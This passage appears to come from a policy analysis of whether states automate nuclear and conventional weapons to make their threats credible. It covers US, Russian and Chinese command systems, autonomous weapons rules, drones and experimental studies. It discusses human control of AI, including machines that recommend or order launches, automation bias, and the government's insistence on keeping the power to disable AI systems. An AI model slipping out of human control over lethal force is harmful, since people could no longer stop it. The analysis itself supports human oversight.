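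Even so, an attacker could not expect to destroy all of America's weapons. About 1,370 American warheads are on ballistic missiles. The 400 Minuteman missiles in silos carry one each, which leaves roughly 970 on submarines. If half of those were at sea when an attack destroyed every silo, bomber base and port, and only half of the surviving warheads reached their targets, about 240 would still arrive. That is 14% of the warheads the United States has deployed. According to General Danilevich, Soviet planners thought a tenth of an arsenal was enough to do unacceptable damage.

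Russia also has submarines, as well as long-range missiles on trucks that can leave their bases and hide, but its officers are less confident that these forces would survive an attack. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, found that Russia's military feared that better American weapons would make its second-strike forces vulnerable. This fear was one reason for its interest in AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in a security journal, warns that AI combined with advanced sensors might one day locate submarines, which could tempt an enemy to strike first.

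These figures don't show whether a launch order would reach the weapons or whether a leader would give one. But they make it harder to justify an automated retaliation system on the grounds that nothing else would survive. If Washington automated its launch decision despite having this many warheads at sea, it would probably do so because it worried about its command links or its president's resolve.

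### From an American warning to a launch

The US Congressional Research Service has described how the United States would respond to a nuclear attack. The table divides the process into stages.

| Stage | What machines do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radars detect and track missiles | Officers assess whether an attack is under way |
| Conference | Connect the participants | Military leaders brief the president and explain the options |
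| Decision | Nothing | The president chooses a prepared plan, asks for another, or waits |
| Authentication | Carry the message | The president gives codes from a card that he carries, and officers check them |
| Launch | Relay the order | Strategic Command passes on the order and crews carry it out |

Machines already do much of the work of early warning, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the present technology semi-automated. The US Air Force began automating this kind of work in the late 1950s with SAGE, a computer network that combined radar tracks of approaching bombers and directed fighters and missiles towards them.

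Only the US president can authorise a nuclear launch. The defence secretary and the generals advise him, but neither they nor Congress can overrule him. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, has written that officers must obey legal orders. According to the Congressional Research Service, doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a revised order than to a refusal.

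An enemy who doubts that the United States would retaliate is mainly doubting the president. The crews act only after the president has decided, and their job is to check that the order is genuine. Replacing them with a computer might save a minute or two, but it would not make a reluctant president more willing to retaliate. A commitment device would have to replace the president's choice, and nobody in the American government is known to have proposed that. Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would instead restrict the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

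A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half that. If the president wants to fire before the first warheads land, analysts estimate that the process leaves him less than 10 minutes to take in the information and decide. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate.

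But the president does not have to fire within those minutes, because submarines could still retaliate hours or days later. The option to launch quickly mainly protects the missiles in silos. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, written before his confirmation, Correll opposed lowering the alert level of these missiles. He argued that because they are dispersed and ready, an enemy could destroy them only with a full-scale attack on the American homeland. His argument supports keeping the missiles ready to fire, and it applies equally well when a person decides whether to launch them.

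### What Strategic Command wants from AI

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the United States is replacing much of its nuclear command network, which by some estimates consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The fullest public account of AI's place in this work is General Anthony Cotton's *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, given to military intelligence specialists in October 2024. Cotton, Correll's predecessor, said that Strategic Command was developing decision-support tools that use AI but remain "human-led". He wanted machines to sort and display data that staff still entered by hand, so that leaders could act on it in time. He also called cybersecurity the linchpin of the new systems.

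Cotton said AI would improve decisions, "but we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". The following month he mentioned *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a computer called WOPR controls America's missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* quoted him as saying that Strategic Command had no WOPR and never would.

Other officials have left slightly more room for automation. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officers said that AI could speed up decisions and help orders reach the forces. They stressed that humans would always have to be in the loop or "at least on" it. Being on the loop is a weaker requirement than the Pentagon's pledge. The same officers said that a machine alone would never decide to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that they were thinking of supporting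 tasks.

Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although it was also adding AI to the cyber defences of the nuclear network. If the government had thought that its nuclear threats lacked credibility and that AI could fix this, it would presumably have given nuclear uses a higher priority.

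Kristensen and Korda likewise expect that all nuclear-armed states use AI for tasks such as predicting when parts will fail, running training simulators and monitoring forces. They present this as an assumption because every government keeps its command system secret.

Correll describes AI more dramatically than Cotton did. He told an audience that the first country to use AI responsibly across sensing, planning and command would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also said the technology should preserve human judgment. The advantage he described comes from knowing more and acting faster than an enemy, which has little to do with convincing the enemy that one has no choice but to carry out a threat.

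### Does Russia plan to fire on warning?

Nobody outside the Russian government knows whether Russia would fire before the first incoming warhead landed. Pavel Podvig wrote on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces in 2019 that "we don't really know".

Some evidence suggests that Russia would launch on warning. Since 2020 it has listed reliable data about a ballistic-missile launch against it among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use. President Putin has described retaliation in a way that resembles launch on warning, and Russia has invested heavily in its early-warning network. That network would be less useful to a state that planned to absorb the first explosions before responding.

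Podvig is sceptical of this evidence, since geography still leaves Russia's leaders too little time to rely on warning alone. He also argues that the investment would make sense even for a state that waits for the first explosion, because early warning gives leaders time to issue the preliminary command.

The missiles are further evidence for his view. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began making missiles that could be launched during a nuclear attack. Engineers hardened the R-36M2, a heavy missile that NATO calls the SS-18, from its electronics to its body, and its black coating apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud. According to Khromov, the programme cost as much as the hardened silos of the previous decade. If the Soviet Union had expected to launch its missiles before any warheads exploded, it would have needed this protection less, though the protection would be useful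 in any war that lasted more than a few minutes.

Russia still relies on this design because its replacement, the Sarmat missile, is late. Kristensen and Korda report that the Sarmat is more than eight years behind schedule and has failed in most of its test launches. One failure in 2025 badly damaged the launch site.

Whether Russia would fire before or after impact greatly affects the risk of accidental war, but it matters less for commitment, because somebody in authority has to act first in both cases. Podvig adds that the Soviet leader could not give the order alone and that the system's designers "made sure of that". If a similar rule still applies, Russia requires more people to agree to a launch than the United States does.

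McDonnell and colleagues found that Russian military writers also "adamantly maintain" that humans should be in the loop, particularly in nuclear operations. The writers worried that enemies might attack through AI systems and that design errors might damage Russia's own forces. The most likely uses of AI in Russia were guiding missiles and combining data from many sensors to give leaders more time. The researchers did most of this work before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so the armed forces' thinking may have changed since.

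### Burevestnik and Poseidon

Two new Russian weapons, Burevestnik and Poseidon, are often described as autonomous. Burevestnik is a cruise missile, and Poseidon is a very large torpedo meant to attack coastal targets. Both have nuclear engines that give them extremely long range. In a 2018 speech, Putin presented them as weapons that American missile defences could not stop.

In October 2025 Russia tested its Burevestnik missile over a claimed 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, an average of some 930 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of an airliner. Kristensen and Korda note that the missile had failed catastrophically several times before and is probably several years from entering service. Putin announced a successful test of Poseidon the same month.

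A weapon that travels alone for 15 hours has to navigate by itself, and it may also choose a route around defences. It is autonomous in that sense, but a person still decides to launch it and gives it a target, as with a ballistic missile, which nobody steers after its engines burn out. The United States is interested in the same kind of autonomy. McDonnell and colleagues list weapons that find their own way through defences, "following authorized launch", among the likely American uses of AI.

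Slow weapons raise the question of whether a leader could cancel an attack after launch. A ballistic missile arrives in about half an hour and cannot be recalled. Burevestnik would take most of a day, and a radio link could in principle let the leader stop the attack. Russia has not said whether such a link exists. Without one, launching the missile would commit Russia completely, but only after a leader had chosen to attack, and the enemy doubts that a leader would make that choice.

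Poseidon could more easily become part of an automatic system. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a torpedo waiting in the deep would be hard to contact. Its designers could program it to attack if a regular signal stopped, which would be automated retaliation. There is no public evidence that Russia has done this. If it had, and wanted the threat to deter, it would need to tell other governments about the signal. Putin has instead publicised the weapons' range and their ability to get past defences. Both features address doubts about Russia's ability to hit its targets with missiles.

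### China's new silos and warning sensors

China has changed its nuclear forces more than Russia or the United States has. It had around 600 warheads in January 2025 and about 620 a year later, and Kristensen and Korda expect further growth. They estimate that China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either country, though far fewer warheads. In December 2025 the Pentagon assessed that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields.

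Silos cannot move and satellites can see them, so they are easy targets. A single missile with several warheads can attack up to ten silos. A state can protect the missiles inside by firing them before the attack arrives. This requires satellites that detect the heat of a launch, radars that track the incoming warheads and a command system that works in minutes. China is building all of these. In its annual reports on China's armed forces, the Pentagon calls the resulting posture "early warning counterstrike" and compares it to launch on warning.

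China probably could not use most of its silos this way today. Kristensen and Korda think that the vast majority of Chinese warheads are in storage, away from their missiles, and that at most about 34 were deployed in January 2026. If more than 100 silos contain missiles, most of those missiles presumably have no nuclear warhead in peacetime, so people would first have to bring warheads from storage and fit them. China's warning system is also still under development.

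These obstacles could disappear in a crisis, and China seems to be removing some of them already. American officials believe a few mobile missile units may have carried warheads during peacetime exercises. They have also said privately that a submarine on near-continuous patrol may be armed. Storing warheads separately from missiles makes an automatic launch physically impossible. It is one of the best safeguards that outsiders can partly observe, and China loses it for each missile it fits with a warhead.

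To Kristensen and Korda, the purpose appears to be a stronger second strike. The size of China's force supports that view. If a surprise attack destroyed 95% of Russia's or China's usable warheads, Russia would have 220 left and China 31, and missile defences might stop some of those. Chinese leaders therefore have good reason to worry about whether they could retaliate, even if nobody questions their resolve.

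Launch on warning might still make a Chinese threat slightly more believable. A leader who expects to lose his silo missiles within minutes is under pressure to use them, and an attacker might take that pressure into account. But the policy would commit the leader only weakly, because he could still wait. He would have reason to, since firing at a false alarm would break China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

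### AI and the Party's control

Chinese officers write a great deal about AI in war but very little about its use in nuclear command. McDonnell and colleagues found plans to transform the armed forces through what Chinese writers call "intelligent warfare", with swarms of unmanned weapons and better target detection. Academics often discussed nuclear uses of AI as a danger to China if other countries moved ahead, but authoritative sources said almost nothing about China's own plans for such uses. The researchers concluded that China would probably consider many of them, partly because it did not want to fall behind.

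SIPRI's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey by Lora Saalman published in February 2026, found that China had still released only limited official information on its nuclear command system, while the United States has historically published a great deal. China does publish material on AI, including its military uses. Citing the survey, the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence institute, describes Chinese work on AI that helps manage warships, language models that evaluate threats, and unmanned systems for surveillance and strikes. All of these could support a commander in a conventional war.

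The best indirect evidence is the Chinese Communist Party's insistence on controlling the armed forces itself. Xi Jinping chairs the commission that commands them, and the leadership controls nuclear weapons especially tightly. Letting a machine fire without a new order from the leadership, or giving an officer advance permission to launch, would weaken that control.

But a desire for central control can also favour automation, as it did with Perimeter. If China keeps more warheads on missiles and still distrusts its officers, it too might want a technical way to release the weapons if its leaders were killed. For now, keeping most warheads in storage lets the Party avoid that choice, but makes its response slower.

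### What outsiders cannot see

Satellites helped make nuclear arms control possible because they could photograph silos and submarines, but they cannot show the rules a computer follows to decide on a launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that nobody can tell what a computer does without seeing the code that is actually running, and that a determined government could disguise even that from visiting inspectors. A program that recommends a strike and one that orders it might run on the same computer in the same bunker and differ only in a single setting that determines whether the system waits for approval.

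McDonnell and colleagues give a hypothetical example that is even harder to classify. After an attack, an AI system could pass launch authority to the highest-ranking survivor who could still contact the forces, so a person chosen by a machine would make the decision. If the system malfunctioned while the president was alive, and another program sent launch orders automatically, an officer without proper authority could start a nuclear war.

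According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, "no serious proposal has emerged" for letting a computer make the launch decision. That is true only if Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 proposal doesn't count as serious. Their proposal was public, but a government could keep its own programme secret, more easily in Russia or China than in the United States, where Congress and the press regularly question the people in charge.

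Human control can also weaken without anyone deciding to remove it, and automation bias is only part of the reason. If all of a president's information comes from the software that recommends a strike, he is formally free to refuse but has no independent basis for doing so.

Such a recommendation can mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that on a given day in a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real attack. The warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 200 days without one. If the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 17%, because false alarms are much more common than attacks. A leader who hears that the system is "99% accurate" could easily believe that an attack is almost certainly under way.

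In November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, and it displayed what looked like a large Soviet attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic exercise contains the same data that a real one would produce. Recognising the mistake required someone who could look beyond the data. Faster warning would help if it gave people more time for such checks, but not if commanders used the time saved to demand a faster decision.

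Cotton seems to have recognised part of this problem. In his speech, he called for research into "cascading effects of AI models" and into unexpected behaviour when AI enters nuclear decisions indirectly.

A leader who merely approves what a machine recommends is almost part of an automatic system, but this would add little to the credibility of a threat. The enemy cannot see how much the leader depends on the software, and the government says publicly that a human is in control. The country would run much of the risk of automation, including accidental war, without the added deterrence that a publicly declared automatic system might provide.

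### Applying the four signs

No public evidence suggests that the United States or China lets a machine make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. Russia's Perimeter system may come close once leaders have switched it on. Russia's newer weapons, Burevestnik and Poseidon, do not, because they steer themselves only after someone has launched them.

All three governments publicize some of their weapons, but none has told its rivals that a strike would follow automatically. China showed several new nuclear systems at a parade in September 2025, and Putin announces missile tests in person.

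The United States, China and Russia have all kept ways to hold back, which makes their nuclear arrangements easier to cancel. An American president can wait and retaliate from submarines. Most Chinese warheads are not on missiles. Russia's leaders, if they still use the preliminary command, can prepare a launch without making it irreversible. The American and Russian arrangements also give leaders a reason to hold back.

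American commanders often say that they want to persuade the adversary. Cotton told his audience that enemies know the United States will always be able to command its forces, which "persuades them to avoid taking action against us". He also said that information systems must be "credible", but he was talking about networks that keep working under attack, so the message to an enemy is that a president's order will get through.

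In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Correll rejected a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, because it would remove some of the uncertainty that deters enemies. He called "calculated ambiguity" the most effective way to deter Russia, China and North Korea. Herman Kahn's computer would have worked from a published list of offences, each with a guaranteed punishment. Correll, by contrast, would rather enemies not know exactly what the president would do, which is possible only if the president still has a choice.

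## Autonomous conventional weapons and the reasons given for them

Many armed forces have conventional weapons that can pick out a target and fire without human approval. Officials justify them by citing speed, numbers, resistance to jamming and a shortage of soldiers. No government is known to have announced a conventional response that its own leaders could not call off.

If states wanted to use automation to commit themselves to carrying out their threats, conventional weapons would be the safest ones to automate. A faulty ship's gun can shoot down an airliner, but it cannot destroy a country. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) also consider automated drones far less risky than an automated nuclear launch, because conventional warheads do much less damage.

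### Stopping an attack or punishing it

Deterrence by denial means persuading an attacker that the attack would fail. It differs from a threat to retaliate, which is meant to leave the attacker worse off even if the attack succeeds.

Suppose an attacker gains 10 if an attack succeeds and loses 5, in wrecked equipment, if the defences stop it. If the defences have a probability q of stopping it, attacking is worth

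10 × (1 − q) − 5 × q = 10 − 15q

and the attacker holds back only when q is above about 67%. The nuclear attacker in the earlier example stood to lose 90 and held back once the chance of retaliation passed 10%. Denial therefore has to work most of the time, which favours faster weapons and more of them.

Denial takes much less resolve than retaliation. A captain whose ship is about to be hit has every reason to shoot the missile down, and no attacker would count on him to hesitate. Automating his gun makes it more likely to hit the missile, but it does not make his threat to fire more believable.

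### Ships and missile defences

The American Phalanx gun, which many navies use as a last defence against missiles, shows how an automatic mode works. A radar searches for fast objects approaching the ship. The computer calculates whether an object's speed and course make it a threat, and a second radar tracks both the target and the stream of bullets so that the gun can correct its aim. In automatic mode the gun opens fire by itself, stops when its computer determines that the target is destroyed, and turns to the next one. In manual mode it does the same calculations but fires only when an operator presses the button.

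A missile flying just above the waves crosses a ship's radar horizon about 27 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second it reaches the ship in 90 seconds, and at three times that speed in 30. Phalanx can hit targets only within about 1.5 kilometres, so it has five seconds to hit the slower missile and less than two to hit the faster one.

The problem is worse when several missiles come at once. If eight of the faster missiles appear together and an officer needs six seconds to approve each shot, he can approve shots at only five before the others arrive.

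Larger systems work on the same principle at longer range. On American ships with the Aegis combat system, the crew write rules beforehand about which tracks to treat as hostile, based on features such as speed, height and direction. The captain decides which rules are active and how much the system may do without human approval, and the crew can block firing altogether. Patriot, a land-based missile defence system, also has an automatic mode that its operators choose and supervise.

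Both automatic and manual modes have led to deaths. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles while its Phalanx was not set to fire automatically, and 37 sailors died. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries that relied heavily on automation shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Commanders therefore turn automatic modes on when they expect an attack and off when friendly aircraft are nearby. A government using these modes as a commitment would instead want the enemy to think nobody could turn them off.

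### What the American rules allow

The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The Department of Defense's updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A weapon that an operator can override still counts as autonomous if it doesn't need the operator's approval.

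The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it leaves undefined. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. The practical controls are reviews by senior officials, and the table shows which weapons need them.

| Type of weapon | What a person does | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or specific group of targets | Not needed |
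| Supervised defence of bases or crewed vessels and vehicles against urgent or massed attacks | Switches it on and can stop it | Not needed |
| Supervised defence of drones and other uncrewed craft | Switches it on and can stop it | Not needed |
| Most other autonomous weapons | Switches it on | Needed before development and again before fielding |
| Mines | Lays them | Outside the directive |

The exemption for defensive weapons covers "time-critical or saturation attacks", so the reasons written into American policy are speed and numbers. The exemption applies only when the target is equipment, such as a missile or a boat, not a person.

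Several other rules would hinder a commitment device. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request new instructions from an operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching off its functions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in an urgent case, but Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver, and the reasons for it, within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

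The department says little about how it applies the policy. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews, a spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon. Such secrecy is normal for a military, but it would be odd if the government wanted its enemies to know which of its weapons could act alone.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the military's use of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed".

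The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision, intervention or termination, and manual control if something failed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Both this draft and the House committee's accepted autonomous weapons in general, but the House version left more to the Pentagon. In the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's language would become law.

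Analysts disagree about whether the definition needs changing. Just Security argues that it needs tightening but no overhaul. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, proposes extending it to software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to many weapons at once. This matters for commitment because conventional retaliation on a significant scale would need many weapons to act together. A government could put the rule for starting retaliation in the software that directs those weapons, without making the individual missiles and drones more complex.

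### Drones that carry on after losing contact

Most drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, which an enemy can jam. CSIS calls this link "the tether" and says most unmanned systems become useless without it. A drone can trail a thin cable instead, but Schwartz and Horowitz point out that cables have drawbacks too. They think more autonomy, with safeguards, could avoid both problems.

The simplest remedy is to automate the end of the flight. The pilot finds and marks a target on the video feed, and software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it even if the signal fails. Under the American directive, such a drone is still semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. A drone sent to search an area for any tank of a certain model would be autonomous, since the directive does not count a type of vehicle as a specific target.

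Ukrainian forces routinely use software that recognises targets and helps drones navigate, according to CSIS. Russia has gone further with the V2U, an attack drone designed to find targets by itself. CSIS gives inconsistent accounts of how far Russia has gone. Its more careful account is that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though Russia has "come closest". It later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

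States also automate weapons to save labour. A strike by one small drone usually takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war, so letting one operator control several drones would save an army a great deal of labour.

A drone that keeps attacking when jamming cuts its signal may be impossible to recall, because its owner cannot reach it either. This loss of control is a side effect of software that keeps the enemy from interrupting an attack someone has already ordered, rather than a deliberate attempt to tie the owner's hands and make a threat credible. Russia and Ukraine also do not need machines to convince each other that they are willing to strike, since both do so every day.

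### Automated defences on land borders

Border defences are closer to the commitment problem, because the defender may be unwilling to fire. If fifty soldiers without insignia crossed from Russia into Estonia at night, shooting them could start a war with a nuclear power, and Russia might expect the Estonian government to spend hours consulting its allies first. Guns that automatically fired at anyone who crossed would remove that hesitation. If Russia knew about them, they would also be a commitment device, even though their immediate purpose was to stop the intruders.

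NATO's plans do not go that far. In July 2025 General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the US Army in Europe, announced an "Eastern Flank Deterrence Line" for the countries nearest Russia, built around shared data, ground-based missiles and unmanned systems. In January 2026 Brigadier General Thomas Lowin of NATO's land command described a largely automated zone along the border. An attacker would have to get through its sensors and robotic weapons before meeting many troops. He said people would still decide when to use the weapons.

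These plans are meant to offset Russia's advantage in numbers close to the border and the time NATO needs to bring up reinforcements. Both are problems of denial, meaning the ability to stop an attack. With a person approving fire, the zone would help a government that had decided to fight, but it would not stop a government from hesitating over that decision.

South Korea tried something similar on a smaller scale in 2010, when it tested the SGR-A1, a sentry gun made by Samsung Techwin, in the demilitarised zone between it and North Korea. The machine used cameras and heat sensors to detect intruders, could demand a password, and carried a machine gun. According to some reports, it had a mode in which it could fire by itself, but the company said it could not shoot without a person's approval.

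The main attraction was that a sensor does not get tired and can replace soldiers on long guard duty. That reason has since become stronger, because South Korea's armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to roughly 450,000 in 2025, as fewer young men reached conscription age.

### American drones and the deterrence of China

American officials present drones as a way to deter China. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Hicks said it would help overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The aim was for Chinese leaders to weigh the risks of aggression each morning and conclude that "today is not the day".

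Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said in 2024 that he wanted to use such weapons to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded Taiwan. This would make the invaders' lives miserable for a month and give him time for everything else. This is a strategy of denial, and it would also give a president a month to decide how far to go, whereas a commitment device would take that time away.

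According to CSIS, Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it for 2027. That is about 240 times as much.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI targeting, and said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheaper ones. The command should begin work by October 2027, and the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term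 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Vincent quotes nothing from the speech or the mission statement about making an American response certain.

The word "deter" on its own is poor evidence of motive, because officials apply it to almost everything they buy. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends more than $1 trillion to meet a list of challenges and "deter our adversaries". The statement covers drones alongside munitions, shipbuilding and alliances.

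Drones could still make American threats more believable by reducing the number of lives a president would risk in carrying them out. China may then find it easier to believe that he would fight. CSIS recounts that after Iran shot down an F-15E in April 2026, the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of people to rescue its crew of two. Like the limited nuclear options that Elbridge Colby favours, drones make a threat easier to carry out but leave the president free not to. They could also make threats less believable, because a government that risks only machines gives less proof that it cares about the outcome.

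### Russian and Chinese statements

Russia's public position leaves it plenty of room to automate weapons. In a 2024 comment, Russia accepted human control over weapons with AI but listed several ways to exercise that control, according to the Arms Control Association. A drone like the V2U could satisfy that position if a commander chose where and when to send it.

Russia's most heavily used drones show how much it values quantity. By CSIS's count, it launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. Most such drones fly to coordinates that people chose before launch. They are useful because they are cheap and arrive in large groups that wear down air defences, and they would have these advantages even if each had a pilot.

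China has addressed irrevocable weapons more directly than either rival. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, it listed five features of the weapons it thought states should discuss. One was "impossibility for termination", meaning nobody could stop the device once it had started. The others were lethality, no human control at any point in the task, indiscriminate effects, and the ability to learn beyond what its makers expected. In 2022 China used much the same list to define weapons it considered unacceptable.

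Critics have long noted that this definition excludes very little. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, China could build almost anything by adding an off-switch. But a commitment device can't have an off-switch, so even on this generous reading China has publicly rejected the kind of weapon that would bind it most firmly.

China is also investing heavily in unmanned weapons, and its September 2025 parade included unmanned combat aircraft and very large underwater drones. Chinese military writers discuss swarms mainly as a way to find more targets and overwhelm defences. As with the American programmes, the stated reasons are about winning battles, though China's published reasons may be incomplete.

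### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government had already rejected UN efforts to control AI, and in 2026 it also rejected limits set by one of its suppliers.

On 9 January, Hegseth had ordered a new policy on the terms that AI vendors must accept, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude AI models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

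Courts have since split over the case. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

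Trump's June memorandum extends the same principle to all suppliers, requiring that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The government is therefore trying to prevent everyone else from shutting these systems down while requiring that its own commanders remain able to. A state that wanted to commit itself to carrying out a threat would have to give up that ability.

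### Has anyone promised a response that cannot be called off?

The nearest conventional example relies on officers rather than machines. In November 2010 North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people, and many South Koreans thought their government had responded too timidly. The following March the defence minister, Kim Kwan-jin, told front-line troops to act first and report afterwards instead of asking whether to shoot. Later ministers repeated the instruction in public. North Korea was clearly meant to hear it and to have less reason to expect that political hesitation would prevent a response. But the instruction only delegates the decision to officers in advance, which is called predelegation, so an officer may still hold fire and the president can change the orders.

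The land mine, the oldest autonomous weapon, comes closest to a threat automated to make it credible. A mine explodes without anyone deciding to fire it, armies often mark minefields so that the enemy knows about them, and clearing one can take weeks. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia. A minefield also gives the attacker what Schelling called the last clear chance, since the mines explode only if the attacker enters. But governments lay mines to slow an invasion. An attacker who stops at the edge suffers no further harm, and a minefield cannot be used to retaliate against the attacker's country.

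Automatic conventional retaliation would be a different kind of system, perhaps one that fires missiles at an enemy's airfields whenever sensors confirm a strike on the state's own airfields. No government has announced such a system. A state would also gain less from it than from a nuclear version, because enemies know that leaders are much more willing to order a conventional counterattack than a nuclear one.

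An automatic response is also risky because anyone who learns what triggers it can try to set it off. The danger would be greater with a weapon that nobody could stop. In a letter to the Pentagon about the directive, US senator Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause incidents. Allies might then restrict American access to bases or airspace.

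Fast conventional weapons might still give governments a reason to automate nuclear ones. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that if AI speeds up conventional war, a government might fear losing its leaders or its army before it could respond, and might automate its nuclear command to be sure of retaliating. A government that was already losing might also try to stop the other side's advance by automating its nuclear threat to make it more credible.

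## Experiments and war games on automated threats

In survey experiments published in 2026, Britons were somewhat more willing to give in to a Russian nuclear threat if a machine would carry it out than if a person would. But the members of Parliament who took part did not find the automated threat more believable, which is the effect automation is supposed to have. War games offer evidence on whether leaders would want such a machine. When players learned that an enemy could disable their nuclear command system, some teams gave launch authority to officers or computers and planned to tell the enemy.

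No government is known to have openly made a nuclear threat that a machine alone would carry out, so researchers can't learn from history how a target would respond. They have instead used imaginary crises, which let them change one detail, such as who gives the final order, and keep everything else the same.

### A nuclear threat to protect the conquest of Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz set their scenario in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended five years earlier, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

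The scenario then has two versions. In one, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he has announced that Russia's AI systems will launch a weapon automatically if its early-warning network detects a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

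Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and said whether Britain should cross it anyway. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use one by mistake if NATO did not cross it.

Threats made to protect a conquest are among those that automation could help most. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the scenario to the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. Sceptics of nuclear blackmail cite that war as a case in which it failed.

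The two researchers consider the scenario a fair test. NATO's promise to defend Estonia and Britain's own nuclear weapons give Britons reasons to stand firm. But Russia once had a partly automated system and has accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, which may make its threats easier to believe. When the study came out, Russia had also not yet pledged "decisive human involvement", a pledge that an announcement like Putin's would contradict.

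### What the public believed

In the first study, in September 2023, 800 British respondents each read one of two versions of the nuclear threat, assigned at random. A difference between the two groups should therefore come from the wording.

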